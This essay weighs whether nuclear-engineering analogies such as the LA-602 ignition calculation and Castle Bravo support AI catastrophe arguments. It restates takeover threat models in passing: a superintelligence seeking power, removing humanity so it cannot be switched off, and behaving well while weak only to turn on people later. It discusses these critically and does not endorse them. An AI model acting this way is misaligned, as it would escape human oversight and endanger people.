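# Does the lack of an established theory break engineering analogies for AI alignment arguments?

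## The analogy, the objection and the two replies

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. When one of today's systems misbehaves, developers can see the problem and retrain it. The argument over engineering analogies concerns a harder case, artificial superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. *Resources for Chapter 10*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines alignment for such a system as getting useful work out of it "reliably and without causing a catastrophe". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, published the book in 2025. They think nobody can do this with present methods and the attempt would kill everyone.

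No superintelligence exists to measure, so the case for danger rests on conceptual alignment arguments, in which people infer how advanced AI will behave from general ideas about goals and optimization. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who reviewed the book, set out its case as a list. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal to another review, reprints the list. Shortened, it is roughly as follows:

1. AI will eventually surpass people at everything.
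2. Developers grow AI systems through training and cannot specify the goals that result, so those goals will not match human values.
3. Power, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence will seek them.
4. Humanity uses resources and might switch the system off, so a superintelligence will get rid of humanity on the way to its goals.
5. A failure of this kind leaves nobody to try again, so developers must succeed at the first attempt.
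6. Therefore superintelligence built with anything like present methods ends in human extinction.

Premise 3 is known in the field as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. None of the six lines contains a measured quantity. The argument relies heavily on the word "goal", and premise 3 applies to a real system only to the extent that it behaves like something with a goal.

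Premise 5 explains the appeal of engineering history. Safety engineers normally build something, watch it fail and fix it. That method is unavailable if the failure kills everyone, so defenders of the argument want cases where people reasoned well about a disaster before one had happened. Their favorite examples, both from nuclear physics, are the wartime calculation of whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and the design of the first reactors. Nuclear examples are still in use. Nielsen (2026) began *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks of superintelligence, with Castle Bravo, the 1954 American hydrogen-bomb test that yielded 15 megatons when its designers expected 6.

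### Two claims inside one analogy

People use the nuclear comparison to make two claims, and they often shift between them. The precedent claim is that engineers foresaw failures by reasoning alone, so alignment theorists can too. The warning claim is that reactors were hard to make safe even with good theory, so AI, which lacks such a theory, will be harder.

The lack of an established theory of AI weakens the precedent claim but strengthens the warning claim. The precedent claim depends on a likeness between the wartime physicist and the alignment theorist. If the physicist had tested equations and the theorist has none, the physicist's success is a poor reason to trust the theorist. The warning claim depends on the difference between them. If the critic is right that nobody has a working theory of how trained systems acquire their goals, AI looks even worse in comparison with reactors.

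Making both claims at once is a problem, because the ignorance that makes AI hard to control also makes it hard to forecast outcomes, including bad ones. Ignorance alone does not show that a system is dangerous. Smiths hardened steel for centuries without knowing what carbon did in it, and their swords mostly worked. Missing theory widens the range of possible outcomes without shifting it toward disaster. The warning claim therefore also needs reasons to think that an unguided process will probably produce something harmful and that nobody could undo the harm. With reactors, physics supplied both reasons, because a chain reaction can grow exponentially and the fission products are poisonous. With AI, they come from premises 2 to 5 of the conceptual argument above, which the analogy was supposed to support.

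The warning claim can still justify precaution. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence puts the chance of ruin anywhere between 0.1% and 30% (invented figures). The upper end might justify very expensive safety measures, but it would not justify the claim that "everyone dies".

### Reactors and alchemy in the book

Yudkowsky and Soares put most of their engineering comparisons in chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", and chapter 11, which the supplement lists in *Resources for Chapter 11* as "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Transformer's *Book Review* complained that five pages on how nuclear reactors work and why Chernobyl happened were misplaced. That seems unfair, since a good part of the book's case depends on them. S.K., a forum commenter who defends the book, calls most of Yudkowsky's arguments in these chapters "meta-level" and gives the reactor comparison as the example. These arguments concern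 what sort of problem alignment is rather than how any AI system works. Wildeford's summary of premise 5 similarly likens the task to getting a college graduate to build a flawless reactor on her first try.

Chapter 12 uses Chernobyl again, this time alongside the Titanic, as an example of a disaster that people in charge played down while it was happening, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*. This point is about human denial, so whether it holds does not depend on what anyone knows about AI.

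The supplement page *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* concedes a good deal. Its answer begins "Yes" and concludes that analogies exist, "but they only apply in narrow ways." It lists ten differences between nuclear weapons and superintelligence. Nuclear weapons do not copy themselves, improve themselves or make plans. Physicists also understand the science of nuclear weapons pretty well. They know what concentration of fissile material sets off the chain reaction, and engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, though the Castle Bravo test was far more powerful than predicted. The page also allows that alignment could be easier than reactor engineering in one respect, because nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, but developers who knew exactly what they were doing could choose a great deal about how an AI thinks.

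These concessions weaken the book's case less than a critic might expect. Physicists understood the bomb, whereas AI developers do not understand their models. This difference weakens the precedent claim, but Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly making the warning claim, and there the developers' lack of understanding is another reason to worry.

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also from the supplement, uses alchemy as its example of a field without theory. It describes alchemists in the year 1100 proposing six plans for turning lead into gold. None of the plans could work, though an onlooker might suppose that one of the six would. By its account, today's alignment plans are in the same position, including plans to measure what models do and plans to have AI systems do the alignment research. In a mature field, it adds, experts would have theories of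 what changes inside an AI as it gets smarter, check those theories against specific data, and know which internal signals to monitor.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the submersible Titan as their example. OceanGate, the company that built it, fitted the carbon-fiber hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges and presented the monitoring as an answer to people who said the hull would fail. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that repeated pressure cycles could damage the hull and that monitoring was not enough because a hull can fail in milliseconds. The company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that OceanGate had data but no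 theory for telling which readings meant danger.

The Titan illustrates the warning claim well but is awkward for the precedent claim. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, outside experts predicted trouble with it because submarine engineering was a mature field. Yudkowsky and Soares would like readers to treat their own warnings like those of such experts, but by their own account AI has no mature field for an expert to come from.

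Critics have other objections to the alchemy comparison. In a footnote to *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objects that early modern alchemists wrote painfully specific, process-oriented texts and that Isaac Newton's alchemy reads much like his physics. This may well be right as history, but it does not help the optimist much, because careful laboratory work still produced no gold. A commenter in a forum discussion of the book instead compares the problem to that of a state that wants an army that will not stage a coup. Nobody finds it mysterious that soldiers sometimes disobey, and tests give moderately encouraging evidence about most of them. The difficulty is knowing whether their training will hold in circumstances that nobody has tested. The choice of comparison matters because alchemists were attempting something that chemistry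 cannot do, so anyone who picks alchemy must already believe that present alignment plans are hopeless in the same way.

### The objection

The wartime physicists had a validated theory, meaning that its quantities could be measured and its predictions had been checked in the range where they were using it. They could look up or measure how readily a nucleus captures a neutron. No instrument measures how strongly a language model holds a goal, and researchers dispute whether "goal" is even the right word. People in the field also say it lacks an established theory. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls it alchemy, and a forum essay, *If you don’t feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, describes AI safety as "still pre-paradigmatic", with terrible feedback loops and its basic questions unsettled. On this view, the physicists drew on a large stock of experiments rather than foreseeing anything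 "by reasoning alone", and an alignment theorist who cites them has no comparable experiments on AI to support the argument.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make the objection most systematically in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a skeptic of a probability. One is induction from past cases, as when an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction through AI has no similar cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but none of these helps predict whether developers will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

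A deductive estimate starts from a model of how the world works, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept such an estimate for only one existential risk, asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate an impact's energy to its frequency, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The method works because an asteroid impact is purely physical. With AI, the unknowns concern technological progress and governance, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no theory from which to deduce an estimate.

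That leaves subjective estimates, in which the forecaster reports a judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "feelings dressed up as numbers" and point to a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. After participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, with a quarter of the experts at 0.25 percent or below and a quarter at 12 percent or above. Among forecasters with strong track records, the median was 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at numbers used in public policy, and they accept that past catastrophes can give qualitative insight. Their argument applies equally to confidently low and confidently high estimates, although they give reasons to suspect that the published figures are biased upward.

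Defenders reply that an event without precedent can still be predictable. Imagine a planet that no meteor has ever struck, whose inhabitants see a body the size of the Moon heading for them. They would not call the outcome unknowable. The skeptic's answer, in a forum exchange over exactly this example, is that the inhabitants face a new event with a familiar mechanism, whereas in AI the mechanism itself is in dispute. Bayes' rule shows why that matters. For two rival accounts $A$ and $B$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

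$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Let $A$ be the view that AI systems will turn on people once they can win, and $B$ the view that they will stay cooperative. Both predict that a weak system behaves well, so the ratio of the probability of good behavior under $A$ to its probability under $B$ is close to 1. Good behavior from a weak system therefore leaves the odds between $A$ and $B$ about where they started, however much of it we observe. Only an observation that is more probable under one view than the other can change the odds.

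The charge of unfalsifiability has the same starting point. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in answer to critics of their own AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the matter, but their argument can be judged separately. They ask that the prediction follow from a theory supported by evidence, not that anyone produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They write that a theory with testable predictions only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable". If a model's friendly behavior is no evidence because a hostile model would act the same way, they add, then a coworker's homemade cookies are no evidence against a plot to poison the office. In the terms of the formula, they think that the starting odds on $A$ should be very low and that Yudkowsky and Soares have given no reason to raise them. Collier, who does worry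 about superintelligence, notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and that the switch to trained neural networks did not change it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects more bluntly that an extraordinary claim is being supported with thought experiments instead of evidence.

This charge can be partly answered, because a claim that is hard to check may still be true. A commenter replying to *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* points to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which states the argument as a conjunction of explicit premises that critics can attack separately. The same commenter grants that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known earlier book on the subject, would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions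 that came true. Häggström (2017) objected to debates in which one side puts nearly all the burden of proof on the other while taking its own hypothesis for granted. He has a point, since "AI will be safe" is as untested as its opposite. But an even burden of proof doesn't entitle either side to confidence, so it helps the warning claim but not a forecast of certain extinction. A December 2025 review in Lawfare reached a similar verdict, calling the book's thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

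The objection also limits how a pessimist may treat other people's plans. In one forum exchange, a pessimist compared long, complicated alignment proposals to perpetual-motion machines with so many parts that their inventors lose track of where energy conservation applies. Objectors answered that physicists can reject a perpetual-motion design unread because the evidence for thermodynamics is overwhelming, and that nothing close to that evidence rules out an alignment scheme. Others explained that the comparison concerned only inventors who hide the central difficulty under detail. On that reading the comparison is fair, and anyone may ask a planner to say plainly how the plan solves that difficulty, but no established law justifies rejecting the plan before the planner answers.

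### The two replies

One reply is that the critic has an idealized picture of engineering. Engineers have often worked from partial models, which get some of the relevant mechanisms right and omit or guess the others, and a standard that disqualified every partial model would disqualify much of the history of technology. A partial model can even support a firm conclusion through a bounding argument, in which the engineer replaces each unknown with its worst plausible value and shows that the conclusion still holds. For example, an engineer who does not know what trucks will cross a bridge can assume that every one is the heaviest the law allows. This reply is right about engineering, but two things limit its use for alignment. First, someone has to know what the worst plausible value is, and in the nuclear cases that knowledge came from tested physics. Second, engineers mostly use bounds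 to show that something is safe. To show by the same method that AI is dangerous, a theorist would have to assume the most favorable plausible value at every step and still arrive at catastrophe. The six-line argument above does not do this, because premise 2 is just an assertion that the goals will not match.

The other reply is that alignment does have a theory. Idealized agent theory is the mathematics of perfectly rational decision makers. Its central idea is that such an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Defenders argue that an agent whose choices don't fit this pattern can be led into sure losses, so capable systems will come to fit it whatever their design, just as every machine obeys energy conservation whatever it is made of. If they are right, a theorist could say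 something about a superintelligence without having seen one. The theorems follow from their assumptions, but a trained neural network may not be close enough to the ideal agent for them to describe it. Physicists settled the corresponding doubt about their own equations by experiment.

### Four questions for each case

Whether either reply works depends on what the engineers in the famous cases knew. Four questions are more useful for assessing this than the general label "theory".

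A theory that holds at one temperature, size or energy may fail at another, so even a long list of measurements is little help if it doesn't cover the dangerous conditions.

An engineer's guess can be a number that nobody has measured yet or an assumption that some process does not matter. A list of guesses drawn up at the time includes only the gaps that people had noticed, so accidents often teach us more about what engineers guessed than design documents do.

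The value of a safety analysis depends partly on whether the designer guesses pessimistically about the unknowns. If the designer assumes a pessimistic value for every unknown and still finds the design safe, the result is informative even if the model is poor. Using the most likely values gives a best estimate, which can be badly wrong in either direction.

The book and its critics disagree most about whether developers could survive a failure and learn from it. Adler, whose review shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible. He presents the problem as being that aligning superintelligence may be "one-strike-and-you're-out". Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI too weak to resist control and AI strong enough to destroy humanity. They argue that cars and airplanes became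 safe through successive versions, and that language models did too between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Collier agrees that continuous progress would give developers more than one attempt.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* answers with the analogy of an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft that bears on deflecting it, but they still get only one attempt. Weaker AI systems likewise offer useful practice on an easier problem, but not a second try at the hard one. A commenter under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* addresses gradual progress directly: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Both sides could be right about the pace of progress and still disagree about how far lessons from systems that cannot take over apply to systems that can. An engineer who runs a reactor at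 low power has equations that relate its behavior there to its behavior at full power, and even those equations have sometimes left out something important. Slow progress would let AI developers study many weaker systems, but it would not by itself give them equations that relate the behavior of those systems to that of more powerful ones.

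## The atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo calculations

Physicists first asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere before anyone had built one. They had equations that related small nuclear reactions in a laboratory to the far larger ones in a bomb, and they used those equations to correctly rule out a disaster they could not test for. In 1954, American designers used much the same physics, with better data, to predict the yield of the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test. The actual yield was between two and three times what they predicted.

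### Teller's question

"Fire" here means nuclear fusion. Light atomic nuclei release energy when they merge, but their positive charges repel, so they rarely merge unless they collide very fast, as they can in very hot matter. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, might start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller spent the next decade pursuing this idea for a hydrogen bomb, and it led him to wonder what else the heat might ignite.

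Edward Teller raised the question of atmospheric ignition at Berkeley in 1942. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) dates the meeting to July and lists eight theorists who attended, including Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls Teller coming into the office and asking what would happen to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can collide and turn into carbon and oxygen, releasing a lot of energy, which might heat the neighboring nitrogen enough to do the same. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

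Bethe meanwhile calculated how often two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their mutual repulsion, and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was quickly convinced. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) quotes an earlier interview, from 1982, in which Bethe said he never believed in the danger and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. The article dates Oppenheimer's journey to July 1943, but Bethe's date of 1942 is more likely because it fits the Berkeley meeting.

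Teller later had Konopinski examine the problem thoroughly. The two apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, but the public version is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which was classified until 1973. It is dated August 14, 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, so it shows how these physicists reasoned but not exactly what they knew at the time of the test.

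It is hard to establish how sure they were by then. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain and had worried only about whether the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would work. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire. The length of the flash so startled James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, that he briefly thought the air had ignited. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions about Trinity had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a motive to make it look safe by comparison, but his letter does suggest that not everyone had been completely certain.

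### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in one million, and calculation "proved the figures slightly less". In Horgan's summary of the same article, Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, a ninth of the other figure. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, he treated three in a million as the probability the wartime scientists had calculated, rather than as Compton's limit.

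Bethe replied to Dudley in the same journal that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan that Compton kept worrying about the question after the theorists had settled it because Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Nautilus also casts doubt on Buck's article because many of its quotations repeat, almost word for word, what Compton had written in his 1956 memoir.

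Three in a million, if Compton said it at all, was most plausibly a limit on the risk he would accept, since it can hardly be a result of the physics. A calculation like the one in LA-602 gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which can't be turned into odds without also judging how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Toby Ord and two colleagues later wrote down a formula for this problem. A forum commenter makes a related point about Bethe's reply. Air either can burn in this way or it can't, so in one sense there was never any probability, but physicists in 1945 could still be more or less sure which was true. A sensible threshold would apply to their confidence, which Bethe's answer about the air did not address.

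### How the calculation works

A fusion fire spreads through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses energy, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared those two rates.

They took the gain from nitrogen alone, because oxygen and the rare gases have more stable nuclei and would yield little. The energy that each nitrogen nucleus contributes per second is

$$G=\tfrac12\,N\,\langle\sigma v\rangle\,Q .$$

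Here $N$ is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, about $4\times10^{19}$, $v$ is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and $Q$ is the energy from one fusion. The factor of one half appears because each fusion uses up two nuclei. The cross section $\sigma$ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, counting only collisions that end in fusion. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds present in hot air.

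For $Q$ they assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle. (An MeV is a million electronvolts; chemical burning releases a few electronvolts per molecule.) For $\sigma$ they assumed 2 barns, or $2 \times 10^{-24}$ square centimeters. That is roughly the area that two nitrogen nuclei cover if pictured as balls, so they were assuming that every pair of nuclei that touched would fuse.

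Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies, and a temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees. With the assumed values, the formula gives an energy gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nitrogen nucleus in air at that temperature. At that rate, the nitrogen would be used up within millionths of a second.

Hot nuclei lose energy in two stages. They pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons emit radiation, called bremsstrahlung, when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The electrons settle at a temperature below that of the nuclei, where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it from the nuclei. The three physicists solved for that temperature and then calculated the loss, $L$.

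They called the ratio $L/G$ the safety factor. It is in the thousands in cooler air and falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. Even at that temperature, radiation would carry off about 1.6 times as much energy as fusion produced, so the reaction would die out. Since the gain is proportional to the cross section, the true cross section would have had to be more than 3.2 barns at that temperature for the two rates to balance.

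"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls the fall in the ratio to 1.6 disquieting, but a bomb would first have to heat a large region of air to 10 MeV. The region has to be large enough for the alpha particles to give up most of their energy inside it, because otherwise they fly out and the region cools. The paper puts the necessary radius at 57 meters. A sphere of air that size contains about $4\times10^{31}$ nuclei. At 10 MeV the average nucleus carries 15 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone would take $6\times10^{32}$ MeV. Complete fission of a kilogram of bomb material releases about $5\times10^{26}$ MeV, so the nuclei would require 1.2 million kilograms. The electrons need heating too, which brings the total to between one and two million kilograms. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The paper also estimates that at most about 1 percent of a fission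 bomb's energy could go into heating the air this way, which raises the requirement to more than 100 million kilograms.

They thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous because it would waste less of its energy as radiation inside the bomb. For this case they added a second kind of energy loss, a form of Compton scattering. Radiation simply escapes from a small hot region, but in a large one it strikes hot electrons on the way out and takes more energy from them. This loss grows with the size of the region. A region large enough to retain its alpha particles is also large enough for these collisions to matter. They calculated that a burning front would quench itself over a distance that is small compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

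They did not find this wholly reassuring. They warned that even a fire that stopped after a few hundred meters might shock the ground and contaminate the air badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They ended by calling further work highly desirable, given the complexity of the argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

### Measured quantities and guesses

LA-602 is a good example of a bounding argument because its authors adopted the method openly. Where knowledge was uncertain, they wrote, they would follow a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". The main inputs look like this:

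| Input | What the authors had to go on | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released per fusion | Measured masses of nuclei | 17.7 MeV every time |
| Repulsion between nuclei | Quantum theory, confirmed in experiments on light nuclei | Ignored in one version, included in the other |
| Cross section for nitrogen fusion | No measurement | 2 barns |
| Side reactions with neutrons, protons and alpha particles | Some measurements, with peaks near an eighth of a barn | Too small to matter beside the 2 barns |
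| Radiation from hot electrons | Well-tested electrodynamics | The full calculated loss |
| Where the fusion products leave their energy | Estimates | In the energy balance, all of it stays where it is produced |
| Other ways in which air might burn | Nothing | Left out |

The third row makes the case interesting because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses with nitrogen, and the whole gain depends on it. Quantum theory still gave good reason to think that 2 barns was near the top of the possible range. A particle can sometimes react with a nucleus as if the nucleus were thousands of times its real size. Slow neutrons do this because their quantum wavelength is long. At the energies in question, though, the wavelength of a nitrogen nucleus is shorter than the nucleus is wide, so it behaves much like a small ball and can't react much more often than it touches another nucleus.

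The figure of 17.7 MeV is a weaker assumption because it isn't the largest value physically possible. If two nitrogen nuclei merged into a single silicon nucleus, the masses imply a release of about 27 MeV. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" sets this reaction aside because such reactions are rare and release their energy as gamma rays, which leave the hot region. That was surely right. But if every fusion had released 27 MeV and the air had kept all of it, the ratio of 1.6 would have fallen to about 1.04, which is indistinguishable from 1 given the rounding. Part of the margin therefore depends on expert judgment about which reactions are common.

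In the opposite case, which Teller first described, the products are carbon and oxygen. These stop sooner than alpha particles, so a sphere 7 meters in radius might be enough. Such a sphere has less than a five-hundredth of the volume, which makes the argument from the size of the bomb much weaker. But this reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, which by simple proportion raises the lowest ratio from 1.6 to about 2.7.

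In public, Bethe relied on a different bound. Writing for readers of the *Bulletin* who had heard that the Navy was about to explode atomic bombs at sea, Bethe (1946) explained that the large amount of inert material in a bomb keeps the surrounding air or water down to roughly a million degrees. That is a twentieth of the temperature at the center of an ordinary star and less than a hundred-thousandth of the temperature at which LA-602 gives its worst ratio. At a million degrees, nuclei collide with less energy than physicists routinely gave them in laboratories. Bethe considered it safe to extrapolate to lower energies, because the quantum theory of the barrier had always agreed with experiments on light nuclei. He thought it was risky to extrapolate to higher energies, where new phenomena would certainly appear.

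Bethe calculated that even at the temperature of a star's center, the most likely reactions in water would fall short of replacing the energy lost to radiation by a factor of at least $10^{26}$. The worst surprise he could think of was a resonance, an energy at which a reaction becomes sharply more likely. Even when he assumed the strongest resonance that theory allows, the result was many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. As an independent check, he noted that the elements in air and water are common in stars, which would already have used them up if they burned easily at such temperatures. He called this only supplementary evidence, because the temperatures inside stars were themselves partly theoretical.

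Bethe's bound shows that the bombs of 1946 could not heat the air nearly enough. In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether the air could burn if something did heat it enough. This took them to temperatures far outside anything tested, where the margin becomes thin and the guesses matter. People who quote LA-602's 1.6 as the margin at Trinity are confusing the two bounds, since the bomb would have had to exceed both to ignite the air.

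Neither bound covers the last row of the table. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" leaves open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, had raised this worry with Bethe in March 1946, before the naval tests. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anyone could foresee what happens far into new territory. He also thought that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak from outside, though he feared a public backlash against science more than the end of the world. Bridgman's objection applies to every bounding argument, because a designer can deliberately overestimate only the dangers that someone has thought of.

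Later work supported the physicists. Switkowski and colleagues measured nitrogen fusion at low energies in 1976, and a recent reader of their results concludes that the cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn, half of what LA-602 assumed. That would roughly double the lowest ratio, to about 3.2, although low-energy measurements bear less directly on the hottest air. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated the conditions needed to ignite a planet. They found that Earth's air and oceans are safe under any circumstances, but that a 20-million-megaton bomb, some 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested, would ignite an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium. Because the theory predicts ignition on a different planet, there is good reason to believe its prediction that Earth is safe.

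In a forum comment that still circulates, the commenter recalled a tutor producing an article from the 1980s which showed that some cross sections from the early 1940s, likely the ones in the safety calculation, were wrong by a factor of a thousand, although physicists had claimed an accuracy of 30 percent. By luck the error was in the safe direction. The commenter gave no citation and invited readers to give the story almost no credence. The story fits LA-602 badly, because LA-602 claimed no accuracy for the crucial cross section. It openly assumed a value, which seems to be too high by a factor of about two. If the true value were instead a thousand times higher than assumed, it would be 2,000 barns, which nuclei of that size can't provide at those energies. The tutor may have been discussing some other number, but he was still right that an error bar means something only if the model behind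 it is right.

### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo prediction used the same physics without the policy of exaggerating dangers, and it was far too low. The United States exploded the device on a reef at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, local time. *ten largest nuclear tests* (2006) gives the yield as 14.8 megatons, two thirds of it from fission. Nielsen gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, while Clark (2001), in *Re*, a mailing-list post that draws on a test veteran's memoir, gives 5 if everything went perfectly.

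The designers had left out a reaction. The fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium. The lithium was there to make tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, which fuses with deuterium more readily than deuterium fuses with itself. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which breaks into tritium and helium when a neutron hits it. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as nearly inert. But a hydrogen bomb produces many fast neutrons, and these can split lithium-7 too, into helium, tritium and another neutron. The device therefore made far more tritium than planned. The extra tritium fused and released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

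The explosion spread radioactive coral over inhabited islands to the east, and the Americans evacuated the people of Rongelap and Utirik only after the islanders had been exposed to the fallout for two days or more. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose 23 crewmen fell ill; one of them died that September. Both the size of the explosion and the fireball's contact with the ground contributed to the fallout. The same bomb exploded high in the air would have produced much less local fallout.

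The lithium-7 reaction was consistent with nuclear theory. The designers underestimated the yield because they were making a best estimate, and so counted a reaction that seemed unimportant as zero. A planner who followed the rule in LA-602 would have counted all the lithium as fuel. The designers predicted 6 megatons with 40 percent of the lithium as fuel, and scaling that to 100 percent gives 15 megatons. This is close to the real yield partly by luck, since yield doesn't scale so simply, but even from this crude bound the test's planners would have known to clear a much larger area.

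An omitted reaction would have done less harm in LA-602 than in a best estimate of a bomb's yield, because LA-602 used a bound that also covers reactions nobody listed. If two nitrogen nuclei can react in an unlisted way, the reaction still can't happen much more often than the nuclei meet, and it can't release more energy than their masses allow. The bound's margin is small, however, in the most extreme case.

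Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, observes that the physicists got one of the two calculations right and the other wrong. He concludes that nobody should stake humanity's future on a record like that, not that ignition had an even chance of happening. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ignition calculation was a cautious bound and the Bravo calculation was a best estimate. But both depended on experts listing the reactions that mattered, and in 1954 experts who already had a working hydrogen bomb left out an important one, which made the danger look smaller than it was. The Berkeley group of 1942 had also made a mistake, though theirs exaggerated the danger. Bethe told Horgan that they thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, and it turned out to be very hard.

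Bravo also weakens the contrast that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between AI and bombs, whose power engineers can roughly calculate in advance. They mention Bravo as an exception, but it is a serious one, because it was the largest device the United States had ever tested and its designers had a validated theory of nuclei. The designers could use tested physics to calculate the effects of the reactions they included, but not to confirm that they had included every reaction that mattered. This is useful evidence for the warning claim.

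### The ignition story in arguments about AI

In July 2026, people who work on AI signed and commented on an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that American companies could probably coordinate, but that he feared an arms race with China. He wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and "chose to run a test detonation anyways". Competition between countries could push AI developers into excessive risks in the same way.

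A long forum reply disputes the history. Its author accepts that somebody at the Manhattan Project raised the alarm, but calls the line in which Oppenheimer tells the project's military chief that the chances are "near zero" at best a dramatization. The author also rejects the claim that the scientists went ahead without knowing whether everyone would die, and adds that the feared fuel was nitrogen rather than oxygen. All this seems right, but the author then overstates the case by saying that the probability was zero. The calculations show that energy losses exceed gains if the inputs are right, and the people who did them asked for more work to check those inputs.

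Zhao's worry about arms races doesn't depend on this example, which fits it poorly. If Buck's article can be trusted, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending the human race, which is the opposite of letting a rival set the level of risk. The decision does look troubling for another reason, which is that the scientists seem to have decided among themselves how much risk was acceptable. Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote a history of American nuclear planning, found no evidence that they ever asked civilian leaders about it.

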